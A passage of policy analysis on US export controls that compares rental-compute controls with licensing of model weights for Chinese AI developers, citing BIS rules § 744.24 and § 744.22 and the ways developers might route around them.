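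Using unrelated clusters is the least realistic of these cases, because the developer would have to coordinate about 14 of them to finish within a year. The sale by a Singaporean company is more plausible, especially if the company has Chinese founders but moved its headquarters before it began training.

Compared with a license requirement for model weights, the rental control covers far more of what Chinese developers do with rented chips, including experiments and serving users. It also applies before training starts, when a refusal can still keep the developer from getting the model. The license requirement applies once the developer has a finished model and needs only a copy of it.

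A control on weights would be most useful for models trained in Virginia, where § 744.24 does not apply. BIS would not need a foreign direct product rule, because the weights would be in the United States. It also would not have to argue that access is an export, since the developer would be sending the file itself to China. BIS could send the developer's American subsidiary a notice under § 744.22 if it could justify a finding of military-intelligence risk, and it could warn the cloud provider not to help with the transfer. The subsidiary could still avoid needing a license by publishing the model.
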